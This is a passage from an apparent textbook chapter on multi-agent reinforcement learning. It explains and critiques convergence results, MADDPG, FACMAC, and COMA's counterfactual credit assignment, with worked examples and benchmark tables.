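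A single learner that trained both policies together could also settle on either solution. The test therefore detects dependence on a particular partner, whatever caused it. Lanctot and colleagues did not run the test on jointly trained agents, so their results do not show how much of the loss comes from learning independently.

Their remedy, *deep cognitive hierarchies*, trains policies at several levels. Agents at level 0 act at random, and each agent above them trains against a mixture of partner policies from different levels, so it has to do well with many partners instead of one. On small4, five levels reduced the loss to 15.6 per cent, almost as much as ten did, while three levels left it at 24.6 per cent. However, the agents' reward with partners from their own run was lower than that of independent learners in four of the five cases. In the pathfinding game it was 17 per cent lower,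 at 90.15 against 108.73.

### When separate gradients converge

Foerster and colleagues write that non-stationarity rules out any convergence guarantee for independent Q-learning. Claus and Boutilier had already proved one for repeated matrix games, and there are broader results for policy gradients. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, study games in which one function Φ of the joint policy tracks every agent's interests. If agent i switches from πᵢ to πᵢ′ while the others stay put, its own expected return Vᵢ changes by exactly as much as Φ:

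Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

This must hold from every starting state. A team with a shared reward always satisfies the condition, because Φ can be the team's expected return. Some games with separate rewards also satisfy it. The game with rewards xy and −xy does not, and its agents circled the equilibrium.

The proof takes three steps:

- The gradient of Vᵢ with respect to agent i's policy equals the gradient of Φ, so agents that each follow their own gradient at the same time are together climbing Φ.
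- Φ is smooth, so sufficiently small steps lead uphill until the gradient has almost vanished.
- With the others held fixed, agent i has a single-agent problem, and in such a problem a policy that the gradient cannot improve is already optimal. Where the gradient of Φ vanishes, no agent can gain by changing alone.

The agents therefore reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, which for a team means a person-by-person optimum. The last step of the argument holds for each agent separately but not for the team as a whole. In the Climb Game, the pair of actions worth 7 satisfies the theorem as well as the pair worth 11 does. In the XOR game, two agents that each toss a fair coin and earn 0.5 also satisfy it, although noisy gradients push learners away from that point.

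Let ε be the most that any agent could still gain by changing only its own policy. With exact gradients, the number of updates grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many. With gradients estimated from samples, Leonardos and colleagues' bound grows with 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) lists later improvements. One method uses less noisy estimates and lowers the exponent from 6 to 4.5. Another, the natural policy gradient, measures a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, and its number of updates grows only with 1/ε.

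Other results bound *Nash regret*, the sum over training rounds of how far the agents are from equilibrium. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) cites a method whose regret after T rounds grows at most like T to the power 4/5 when agents learn only from the rewards they receive. The bound on the average gap therefore halves each time training becomes 32 times as long. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) uses the same agent-by-agent gradient argument for games where an agent's objective need not be a sum of rewards.

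Leonardos and colleagues assume that every agent sees the state, but agents in a Dec-POMDP do not. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, drop this assumption. They instead assume that each agent has its own part of the state, which only its own actions affect, and that the agents influence one another only through their rewards. They also require the underlying game to have a potential function, which a team's shared reward provides.

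The effect of older history on an agent's beliefs about the state must also fade. When two different histories are followed by the same action and observation, the difference between the resulting beliefs must shrink to at most a fixed fraction of its previous size. If that fraction is one half, ten such steps reduce any initial difference to less than 0.1 per cent. An agent can then act on a short window of recent observations instead of its whole history.

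Under these conditions, agents that learn separately and never communicate reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the resources they need do not grow exponentially with the number of agents. In simulations of a shared radio channel and a cooperative navigation task, longer windows brought the agents closer to equilibrium.

Under the assumption of separate states, no agent can affect another's part of the state. The transition probabilities for each agent's own part therefore stay fixed as the others learn, and only its average rewards change. The box-pushing task does not satisfy this assumption, because the large box moves only when both robots push.

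### Why small steps reduce the drift

One update can shift an agent's environment only as far as the other agents' policies move. The *total variation* TV between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Writing P̃ᵢ and π̃ⱼ for the versions after an update, in any given state and for any action of agent i,

TV(P̃ᵢ, Pᵢ) ≤ TV(π̃₋ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Σ TV(π̃ⱼ, πⱼ)

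where the sum runs over all agents j except i. The first inequality holds because Pᵢ averages the same fixed probabilities P before and after the update, and only the weights differ. For the second, replace the old policies with the new ones one agent at a time and add up the changes.

If the partner in the XOR game jumps from 0.9 to 0.1 in one update, agent 1's estimate for action 2 is wrong by 0.8. The error is smaller if the partner changes gradually and agent 1 tries action 2 in every round with a step size of 0.1. If the partner moves by 0.02 per round, the estimate averages about 0.28 when the partner reaches 0.1, an error of about 0.18. If the partner moves by 0.002 per round, the estimate averages 0.12, an error of 0.02.

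The shifts add up across a team. If five agents each change their policy by 0.05, the changes in the other four can move a single agent's transition probabilities by up to 0.2. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022) apply this reasoning to proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*. PPO is a policy gradient method that limits, or clips, how much an update can gain by changing an action's probability. Sun and colleagues argue that larger teams need a tighter limit, and they found in StarCraft battles that the right clipping range depended strongly on the number of agents.

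Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than they suggest. It puts a lower limit on how much an agent's return improves. Apart from a common factor, this limit is the estimated gain from all agents' updates minus

2NγξD / (1 − γ)

Here N is the number of agents, ξ the largest possible size of an advantage, and D the total change in all the policies. Sun and colleagues conclude that the return improves if D is small enough. But the estimated gain is at most 2ξD, and the penalty also shrinks in proportion to D. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if γ is below 1/(N + 1), which is 1/6 for five agents, while designers usually set γ close to 1. The corresponding single-agent bound avoids this problem because its penalty shrinks with the square of the policy change.

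Leonardos and colleagues give a firmer reason to take small steps when a team shares a reward and sees the state, because such steps increase the team's return. However, small steps do not change the direction of the gradient. At the random start of the Climb Game, the gradient favours action 3 for both agents, however small the step.

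## MADDPG, a critic that sees every agent's action

Small steps slow the drift in an agent's environment. Another approach is to give the learner a record of what the other agents did. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) does this with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). Each agent has its own actor, which uses only that agent's observations, and its own critic, which takes in the observations and actions of all the agents.

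MADDPG extends DDPG, a single-agent method for continuous actions such as forces. A DDPG actor outputs a single action μ(o) for each observation o instead of a probability distribution over actions. The critic estimates the value of an action, and training adjusts the actor's weights to increase that estimate. Suppose the critic's estimate rises by 3 for each extra unit of force, and the actor's output rises by 0.5 for each unit added to one of its weights. The gradient for that weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the update increases the weight.

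### One round of training

Let x be the critic's information about the situation, which in the simplest case is all the agents' observations together. Training repeats these steps:

1. Each agent i takes the action μᵢ(oᵢ) plus some random noise for exploration.
2. The replay buffer stores x, all the actions, all the rewards and the next situation x′.
3. Each agent draws a random batch from the buffer and computes a target for its critic.
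4. Each agent moves its critic towards the targets and its actor up the critic's slope.
5. The *target networks*, which are slow-moving copies of all the actors and critics, move slightly towards the current networks.

The target for agent i's critic is

y = rᵢ + γ Q′ᵢ(x′, a′₁, …, a′_N), with a′ₖ = μ′ₖ(o′ₖ)

The primes on Q and μ mark the target networks. The critic then reduces the average squared error

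L = E[ (Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) − y)² ]

With a reward of −0.2, γ = 0.95 and a target critic's estimate of 60, the target is 56.8. The target networks keep it from changing sharply with every update. Lowe and colleagues moved them 1 per cent of the way towards the current networks at each update, so halving a gap takes 69 updates.

The actor's gradient is

∇J(θᵢ) = E[ ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) ∇ₐᵢ Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aᵢ, …, a_N) ], with aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

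Agent i's own action comes from its current actor, but the other agents' actions come from the buffer.

Each agent has its own critic, so the agents can have different or even opposite rewards. A team with one shared reward could use a single critic, and Amato presents the cooperative version that way. He also points out that the actors have no memory and respond only to the latest observation. Lowe and colleagues say the method would also work with memory, but they did not use it in their experiments.

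The critic has a slope with respect to an action only if that action can vary continuously. For discrete actions, such as choosing one of several messages, Lowe and colleagues used the *Gumbel-Softmax* estimator. It replaces the hard choice with noisy weights, with nearly all the weight on one option, so small changes in the actor produce small changes in the weights.

### What stays the same when the other agents learn

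Lowe and colleagues justify the critic's extra inputs with an equation. For any old policies π and new policies π′,

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π₁, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π′₁, …, π′_N)

Given the state and every agent's action, what happens next does not depend on the policies that chose those actions. In that sense the environment is stationary even while all the agents learn.

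The equation is correct, and it makes old data much more useful to the critic. In the previous section's XOR example, an independent learner valued action 2 at 0.9 instead of 0.1 because the stored rounds were played with the partner's old policy. A centralised critic learns from the same rounds that action 2 earns 1 when the partner takes action 1 and 0 when the partner takes action 2. Both values remain correct however the partner's policy changes.

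In tasks with more than one step, though, a value also depends on what the agents will do later. Suppose two agents can enter either a room where they collect 0.6 or a room where they play the XOR game once, with no discounting. While both agents choose at random in the XOR game, entering that room is worth 0.5, so they should take the 0.6. Once they have settled on different actions, entering the XOR room is worth 1. Its value has doubled because the policies changed, even though the transition into the room is the same.

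MADDPG can follow such changes because it recomputes each target from the target actors instead of storing it. The critic still lags while the target networks and its own estimates catch up.

The equation also uses the true state s, but the critic may receive only the agents' observations. If the observations leave part of the state hidden, the likely value of that part depends on how the agents reached the situation, and therefore on their past policies.

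Old data affects the actor's update more seriously. In the XOR example, the centralised critic has learned all four rewards correctly. But the update for agent 1 averages over the partner's stored actions, so it values action 2 at 0.9 and action 1 at 0.1, the same error that the independent learner made. Agent 1 moves towards action 2, although its present partner makes that the worse choice. This averaging also explains why, in the experiments of Tilbury and colleagues on the game with reward xy, MADDPG's updates followed the partner's average action in the log.

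Researchers have disagreed about how much a centralised critic helps with non-stationarity. In their 2019 survey, Papoudakis and colleagues wrote that each agent trained this way "perceives the environment as stationary". Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Trust Region Decomposition*, argued that centralised critics cannot mitigate the harm non-stationarity causes. One reason they give is that the critic influences an actor only through the direction of its updates, while the actor still responds to local observations alone. The other is that the critic learns about the other agents only from samples of their behaviour, so it needs more samples when their policies change fast.

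The second reason applies to the values of later steps, as in the example with two rooms, but not to the rewards and transitions, which the critic can learn from any policy's data, so "cannot mitigate" is too strong. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* takes the middle position that both kinds of critic must track changing policies, but a centralised one has steadier targets because the other agents' actions are not a source of noise.

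Li and colleagues propose limiting how far policies move. They call the learning process δ-stationary for an agent if the KL divergence between its transition probabilities before and after an update by the others never exceeds δ. Their first theorem states that this divergence is proportional to the change in the others' joint policy. This can only be an upper limit, because if the others' actions do not affect what the agent observes next, its transition probabilities stay the same however much the others' policies change. An upper limit is enough for their purpose, though setting δ to zero would stop learning altogether.

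The MAMT algorithm gives each agent its own limit on policy change and adjusts that limit according to how strongly the agents' values depend on one another. In four cooperative tasks, it earned higher rewards than MADDPG and other methods with centralised critics. A simpler version with the same limit for every agent did about as well in the two tasks with few agents. MAMT also uses centralised critics, so these results support limiting policy updates but are not evidence that the critics are useless.

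### A proposition about noisy gradients

Lowe and colleagues also argue for a centralised critic because policy gradient estimates are noisy. In their Proposition 1, each of N agents chooses 0 or 1, and agent i chooses 1 with probability θᵢ = 0.5. The team earns 1 if all the actions are equal and 0 otherwise. They state that the chance that a policy gradient estimated from one sample points in the right direction is proportional to 0.5ᴺ.

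This cannot be right for the reward as stated. The expected reward is θ₁ × … × θ_N + (1 − θ₁) × … × (1 − θ_N), and its slope in each θᵢ at 0.5 is

0.5ᴺ⁻¹ − 0.5ᴺ⁻¹ = 0

The gradient is zero at that point, as it is for two agents tossing fair coins in the XOR game, so there is no right direction. The proof in the appendix uses a different reward, which is 1 only if every agent chooses 1. The slope is then 0.5ᴺ⁻¹ for each agent, and the proposition holds.

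With this reward, a sample in which any agent chooses 0 earns nothing and produces no update, so it never pushes the agents in the wrong direction. When all agents choose 1, the update raises every θᵢ. This happens with probability 0.5ᴺ, which is 25 per cent with two agents and about 0.1 per cent with ten.

Lowe and colleagues also compare the average gradient with its standard deviation. The ratio is 1/√(2ᴺ − 1), or 0.58 for two agents and 0.03 for ten. A learner therefore needs 3 samples with two agents and 1,023 with ten to reduce the standard error to the size of the average gradient.

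They write that a centralised critic helps because it removes the uncertainty about other agents' actions. In this game, however, it does not help an ordinary policy gradient. The game has one step and no chance events, so a perfect centralised critic predicts exactly the reward each joint action earns, and the update is the same with or without the critic.

MADDPG uses the gradient of the critic with respect to the agent's action instead, but that action affects the reward only when all the other agents choose 1. If ten agents have been choosing at random, this happens in about 2 of the 1,024 records in a batch. The proposition is a good reason to be wary of rewards that require many agents to act together, but it is weak evidence that MADDPG's critic solves the problem.

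### The first experiments

Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in a simple two-dimensional world where agents move, push each other and send messages. They trained with ten random seeds on the tasks that agents clearly solve or clearly fail, and with three seeds on the rest.

In *cooperative communication*, a speaker is told the colour of a target landmark but cannot move. A listener can move and sees the positions and colours of three landmarks, but doesn't know which is the target. Both receive a reward based on the listener's distance from the target, so the speaker has to learn to name the colour and the listener to follow the message. After 25,000 episodes the results were as follows.

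| Method | Listener's mean distance from target | Episodes in which it reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.133 | 84.0% |
| DDPG | 0.456 | 32.0% |
| DQN | 0.754 | 24.8% |
| TRPO | 1.573 | 20.6% |
| Actor-critic | 2.071 | 17.2% |
| REINFORCE | 3.333 | 13.6% |

The other methods in the table trained each agent separately. Their listeners typically ignored the speaker and moved to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suggest the cause was an inconsistent learning signal, since a speaker that names the right colour still gets a poor reward if the listener goes the wrong way. Ordinary policy gradients did learn an easier version in which the listener only had to reproduce the speaker's observation in a single step.

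MADDPG's advantage here may come from the extra information its critic has rather than from stationarity. The listener's critic receives the speaker's observation, which identifies the target landmark from the start of training, so it can signal to the listener's actor that a movement was good even before the messages make sense. Until the speaker's messages become informative, a local critic has to average over the three possible targets, which makes the middle of the landmarks a reasonable place to go.

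In *cooperative navigation*, agents spread out to cover all the landmarks without colliding. With three agents, MADDPG had 0.209 collisions per episode, against 0.375 for DDPG, and its agents were about 5 per cent closer to the landmarks. With six agents, the distances were practically equal (3.345 and 3.350), and MADDPG had only 14 per cent fewer collisions. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) reports that the released code first assigns the collision penalty to the agents that collide, then shares it among the whole team. The reward is therefore fully cooperative, so the separate critics all estimate the same value.

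The tasks with opponents gave larger differences. In *physical deception*, cooperating agents know which landmark is the target and an adversary does not, so the agents do best by covering every landmark. With two agents and two landmarks, MADDPG agents reached the target in 94.4 per cent of episodes against a MADDPG adversary, which reached it in 39.2 per cent. Against the same kind of adversary, DDPG agents reached it in 68.9 per cent of episodes and the adversary in 59.0 per cent. With four agents and four landmarks, the MADDPG agents succeeded in 81.5 per cent of episodes and the DDPG agents in 35.7 per cent.

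In *covert communication*, Alice sends Bob one of two messages, encoded with a key that only they share, while Eve tries to read it. Eve can be right half the time by guessing.

| Alice and Bob | Eve | Bob's lead in points | Bob correct | Eve correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 44.4 | 96.5% | 52.1% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 52.4 | 96.8% | 44.4% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 1.0 | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 25.1 | 92.7% | 67.6% |

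Lowe and colleagues highlight a relative success rate of 52.4 per cent for MADDPG against 25.1 per cent for DDPG. These figures are Bob's lead in accuracy over a DDPG-trained Eve, in percentage points. Bob's own accuracy was above 90 per cent in both cases. The gap was wider against a MADDPG-trained Eve, where Bob led by 44.4 points with MADDPG and 1.0 with DDPG.

The results in *predator-prey* were mixed. When the prey was 30 per cent faster than the predators, MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. But that comparison changes the algorithm on both sides. Against the same MADDPG prey, MADDPG predators made 11.0 touches, barely more than DDPG's 10.3. When the prey was twice as fast, MADDPG predators touched MADDPG prey less often than DDPG predators did, 0.202 times per episode compared with 0.298.

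### Guessing the others' policies, and training several

The formula for the critic's target requires every agent's policy, because the critic needs to know what the others would do next. That information is usually available in a simulator. Where it is not, Lowe and colleagues let each agent i learn a model μ̂ⱼ of every other agent j, by making j's recorded actions as likely as possible with a small bonus for entropy:

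L = −E[ log μ̂ⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ) + λH(μ̂ⱼ) ]

H is the entropy and λ was 0.001. The agent then uses the models' predictions in place of the true target policies. In cooperative communication, the agents reached the same success rate as with the true policies, although the speaker's model of the listener was quite inaccurate. This removes only part of the central information, because the agent still needs the others' observations and actions during training.

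*Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) reports that predators learned faster when a model trained beforehand predicted their peers' actions. Sampling recent records from the replay buffer more often also sped up learning, but only later in training. Partners in recent records behave more like the present ones, which reduces the error in the actor's update. Both results come from one predator-prey environment.

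Lowe and colleagues' other extension deals with agents that adapt too closely to one opponent. Each agent has K sub-policies, with a separate replay buffer for each sub-policy, and draws one at random for each episode, so its partners and opponents have to cope with several styles of play. Lanctot and colleagues trained agents with a mixture of partners for a similar reason.

The cooperating teams gained much less from sub-policies than their opponents did. In physical deception, an adversary with several sub-policies stayed at the goal for 5.55 frames on average against ordinary agents, compared with 4.25 for an adversary with one policy. In predator-prey, giving the prey two sub-policies cut the predators' catches from 0.201 to 0.125, while giving the predators several sub-policies raised them only to 0.211.

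To speed up learning, Lowe and colleagues made cooperating agents use the same policies within each episode. If teammates draw their sub-policy together, the draw is common randomness, and the team's behaviour over many episodes is correlated even though each agent acts on its own observations. As in the game of two coins and a guesser, this correlation can help a team against an opponent that adapts. The experiments did not separate this effect from the benefit of training against varied opponents.

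### Updating each agent against its present partners

Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*, changed both the actor's update and the critic. Their update replaces every agent's stored action with the action its current actor would take:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇μ ∇_μ Q(x, μ₁(o₁), …, μₙ(oₙ)) ]

No new data is necessary, because the buffer already contains the observations that the actors need.

Suppose two agents choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and both receive x + y − 10(x − y)². The best choice is x = y = 1, but x and y must rise together because the reward penalises any gap between them. Agent 1's gradient is 1 − 20(x − y). If both agents start at 0 and use each other's current actions, both gradients are 1 and stay at 1 as x and y rise together. If agent 1 instead uses stored actions of its partner that average 0, its gradient reaches zero at x = 0.05, and it can go further only as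 newer actions slowly fill the buffer.

Peng and colleagues tested a game of this kind, with a narrow path of rising rewards from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and small penalties everywhere else. MADDPG soon got stuck, but with the new update it reliably found the best solution.

They attribute the success to their gradient optimising over all the joint actions, whereas MADDPG's optimises over each agent's actions separately. They illustrate this with the starting point (0, 0), where they say each agent's own gradient is zero but the joint gradient points along the path. This cannot happen with a differentiable critic, because by the chain rule the joint gradient consists of the agents' own gradients, each taken at the partners' current actions. If all of them are zero, so is the joint gradient. The learned critic presumably smooths the narrow path enough to give each agent a slope to follow. The new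 update matters because it uses current actions, but it can still stop at a person-by-person optimum, where no agent gains from a small change of its own.

FACMAC's other change is a *factored* critic, which combines one value per agent:

Q(x, a₁, …, aₙ) = g(s, Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ))

In the standard version, g rises whenever any agent's value rises, as in QMIX. QMIX needs this property because each of its agents chooses the action with the highest individual value. FACMAC has separate actors, so g can take any form, including one that can represent the payoffs of the XOR game.

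Standard FACMAC got stuck in the game with the narrow path, while the unrestricted version solved it. The unrestricted version also learned to catch prey in a variant of predator-prey where standard FACMAC and MADDPG learned nothing useful. But it did clearly worse than standard FACMAC on harder StarCraft maps, so the extra freedom made learning harder there.

On six StarCraft maps, standard FACMAC beat MADDPG clearly on four and matched it on two. MADDPG learned nothing useful on the two hardest, MMM2 and 27m_vs_30m. Peng and colleagues also tried each change alone:

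- On 2c_vs_64zg, where two agents each have a very large number of actions, the new update clearly improved MADDPG.
- On MMM2 the new update did not rescue MADDPG, but a factored critic with the old update did better, and both changes together did best.
- On a simulated swimming robot controlled by two agents, the new update made no difference. With ten agents it helped only in combination with the factored critic.

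The stale actions in MADDPG's update were therefore a real problem, but on large teams the critic was often the first obstacle.

### The critic's growing input

Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that the critic's input grows linearly with the number of agents, depending on what x contains. In cooperative navigation, the combined observations grow quadratically. With N agents and N landmarks, each agent observes the relative positions of N − 1 teammates and N landmarks, a total of 4N − 2 coordinates. Together, the agents' observations contain N(4N − 2) coordinates, or 30 for three agents, 132 for six and 380 for ten, and each agent trains its own critic on all of them.

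Peng and colleagues saw the effect in predator-prey with six and nine agents, where MADDPG's predators spent most of their time chasing one another, while FACMAC's predators chased the prey.

Lowe and colleagues suggested a critic that considers only nearby agents. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) tested this idea as MADDPG-K. On the same family of small tasks, it performed about as well as MADDPG as the number of agents increased, and tended to learn faster. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) removed central training, and in one version the agents exchanged information over a network as they learned. These versions had results comparable to the original with less computation. At least on these tasks, much of the full critic's input seems unnecessary.

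### MADDPG in independent benchmarks

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, tuning each algorithm separately for each environment and running five seeds. MADDPG did worse than every algorithm except COMA on most tasks. The table shows the best average returns on six of the tasks, where higher is better. Independent Q-learning and independent actor-critic have only local critics, whereas MAPPO has a centralised critic that does not take actions as input.

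| Task | MADDPG | Independent Q-learning | Independent actor-critic | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener | −13.56 | −18.36 | −12.60 | −10.68 |
| Covering landmarks | −141.70 | −132.63 | −134.43 | −133.54 |
| Predator-prey | 12.50 | 22.18 | 17.44 | 18.52 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 3.96 | 13.69 | 10.70 | 17.78 |
| Foraging, four agents and three items | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Tiny warehouse, four robots | 0.54 | 0.72 | 26.34 | 49.42 |

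The first task is Lowe and colleagues' cooperative communication, which involves a speaker and a listener. Separately trained agents had failed badly on it, but here an independent actor-critic did as well as MADDPG. However, Papoudakis and colleagues gave the actor-critic, like all methods that cannot reuse old data, ten times as much experience to learn from. Independent Q-learning, which had the same amount of experience as MADDPG, did worse than MADDPG on this task, better on the next four, and about equally badly in the warehouse.

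Papoudakis and colleagues blame the biased gradients of the Gumbel-Softmax estimator, which MADDPG uses here because the tasks have discrete actions. MAPPO's results make it unlikely that centralised critics in general were the problem.

Tasks with continuous actions are a fairer test of MADDPG, and the evidence from them is divided. *BenchMARL* (2023) compared algorithms on three tasks in a two-dimensional physics simulator, with three seeds per experiment. The versions with centralised critics, including MADDPG, performed best overall.

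In *CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2025), many agents steered towards their own goals among obstacles and one another. MADDPG's success rate was 0.0, even when each agent had a separate critic. The agents control continuous forces, so Gumbel-Softmax cannot explain this failure. Pshenitsyn and colleagues point to the size of the critic's input and the difficulty of working out which agent deserves credit for a shared result. In their tests, soft actor-critic, another actor-critic method, also did better with independent learners than with a centralised critic.

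MADDPG is now mostly a historical reference point. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven algorithms, chosen partly because they are widely used as baselines, and MADDPG is not among them. Amato writes that MADDPG is no longer widely used, although many later methods have adopted its centralised critic.

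## COMA, credit for each agent's own action

MADDPG gives every agent its own critic, which suits agents with different rewards. COMA, introduced the same year in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017), is meant for teams that share one reward. It uses a single centralised critic to estimate how much each agent's own action contributed to the team's result.

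### One reward for everyone

A shared reward measures how well the team did but not which agents were responsible, which creates the *credit assignment problem*. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a warehouse where agents A, B and C carry a fridge together while D does nothing. All four receive the same reward, so the update makes both the others' lifting and D's idling more likely.

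The error averages out over many samples, because the others earn the reward for the fridge whether D idles or not. But the updates are noisy, and get noisier as the team grows. Suppose ten agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and the team's reward is the number of 1s. Choosing 1 instead of 0 raises the reward by 1, while the other nine agents' choices make it vary with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 100 agents, the standard deviation is about 5.

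MAPPO updates every agent using the advantage of the joint action. According to *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the resulting credit problem makes gradients noisier and learning slower.

### Difference rewards

An older remedy changes the reward that each agent learns from. A *difference reward* compares what the team earned with what it would have earned if agent i had taken some default action cᵢ:

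Dᵢ = r(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − r(s, cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. In the counting example with a default of 0, Dᵢ is 1 if agent i chooses 1 and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the others do. The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action, so any change of action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, also used a version called the *aristocrat utility*, which subtracts the team's reward averaged over all of agent i's possible actions instead of the team's reward under one default action. In their test, each agent decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, and the team had to make the errors of the chosen devices cancel out. With 100 agents, learning from the aristocrat utility worked best, while agents that learned from the team's reward made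 poor progress. With 1,000 agents, the aristocrat utility did up to 20 times better than the best set found by random search.

Difference rewards depend on the outcome of a default action that agent i did not take. A simulator can replay the step with agent i's action changed, but this requires an extra simulation for every agent at every step. It is also impossible in StarCraft, where researchers cannot set the game to an arbitrary state. The right choice of default action is often unclear as well.

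### The counterfactual baseline

COMA replaces the extra simulations with the critic's estimates. Agent i's advantage is

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ πᵢ(b | hᵢ) Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ)

where the sum runs over every action b that agent i could have taken. This sum is the *counterfactual baseline*, the average value over agent i's alternative actions with the other agents' actions held fixed. It has the same form as the aristocrat utility, but Q also includes the rewards of later steps.

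In the earlier example of two robots in front of the large box, a joint push has a value of 79.9, a lone push −4.7, and no push −0.2. If each robot pushes or stays with equal probability, the average over the four combinations is 17.6. When robot 1 pushes and robot 2 stays, the ordinary advantage is therefore −4.7 − 17.6 = −22.3 for both robots.

COMA assigns most of the blame to robot 2, which failed to push. If robot 2 stays, robot 1 can get −4.7 by pushing or −0.2 by staying, so its baseline is −2.45 and its advantage is −2.25. If robot 1 pushes, robot 2 can get 79.9 by pushing or −4.7 by staying, so its baseline is 37.6 and its advantage is −42.3.

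### Why the baseline adds nothing on average

Like any baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action, COMA's leaves the average gradient unchanged. To see this, fix the state, the agents' histories and the other agents' actions. The baseline is then a constant, B, and its contribution to agent i's gradient, averaged over agent i's own action, is proportional to

Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) B ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) = B Σ ∇πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) = B ∇1 = 0

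The first step holds because π times ∇ log π equals ∇π. The second holds because the probabilities of agent i's actions add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Since the contribution is zero for every state, every set of histories and every choice of actions by the other agents, it is zero overall.

With two actions of probability p and 1 − p, the derivatives of the log-probabilities with respect to p are 1/p and −1/(1 − p). Multiplying each by the baseline B and averaging over the two actions gives p × B/p − (1 − p) × B/(1 − p) = B − B = 0.

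The proof depends on the joint policy being a product of the agents' individual policies. Because the agents draw their actions independently, fixing the others' actions does not change the probabilities of agent i's actions. If a teammate chose its action after seeing agent i's, the baseline would depend on agent i's action through the teammate's, and its contribution to the expected gradient would no longer cancel out.

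The result also removes a difficulty with the aristocrat utility. When an agent learns values from this utility, the utility depends on the agent's policy and the policy depends on the utility. COMA's baseline also depends on the policy, but this dependence does not change the average gradient.

### One output per action

A critic with a separate output for every joint action would need |A|ⁿ outputs, which is 100,000 for five agents with ten actions each. COMA's critic, which all agents share, takes the other agents' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of agent i. In this example it needs only ten outputs, and one pass through the network gives all the values that agent i's baseline needs.

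The actors share one recurrent network, which takes the agent's identity as one of its inputs. Foerster and colleagues trained only on fresh episodes, so COMA's updates average over the partners' current behaviour, whereas MADDPG's average over stored actions.

COMA trains its critic on TD(λ) targets, which mix estimates made over different numbers of steps. The n-step estimate adds up n rewards and the critic's own value for everything after them. With λ = 0.8, the one-step, two-step and three-step estimates have weights of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, and each further weight is 80 per cent of the one before.

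### The Climb Game again

Better credit does not lead the agents to the best pair of actions in the Climb Game, where the reward is 11 when both take action 1 but can be −30 when their actions differ. The table shows agent 1's baseline and advantages for each action of agent 2, assuming both agents choose uniformly at random and the critic is exact.

| Agent 2's action | Baseline | Advantage of action 1 | Advantage of action 2 | Advantage of action 3 |
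|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.33 | 17.33 | −23.67 | 6.33 |
| 2 | −5.67 | −24.33 | 12.67 | 11.67 |
| 3 | 1.67 | −1.67 | −1.67 | 3.33 |
| Average | −3.44 | −2.89 | −4.22 | 7.11 |

When agent 2 takes action 1, COMA gives agent 1 a large positive advantage for doing the same. But agent 2 takes action 1 only a third of the time, and when it takes action 2, agent 1's advantage for action 1 is negative and even larger in magnitude. On average, action 3 has the highest advantage, so agent 1's policy shifts towards it.

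These averages are the same as with the ordinary advantage because the baseline cannot change the average gradient. COMA can reduce the noise in the updates, but with an exact critic its updates point, on average, in the same direction as those of any other policy gradient with one policy per agent.

### Four battles in StarCraft

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in four small StarCraft battles between equal teams: three marines a side (3m), five marines (5m), five wraiths (5w), and two dragoons with three zealots (2d_3z). The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy. The team's reward at each step was the damage it dealt minus half the damage it took, plus 10 points for each enemy killed. A win added 200 points plus the team's remaining health.

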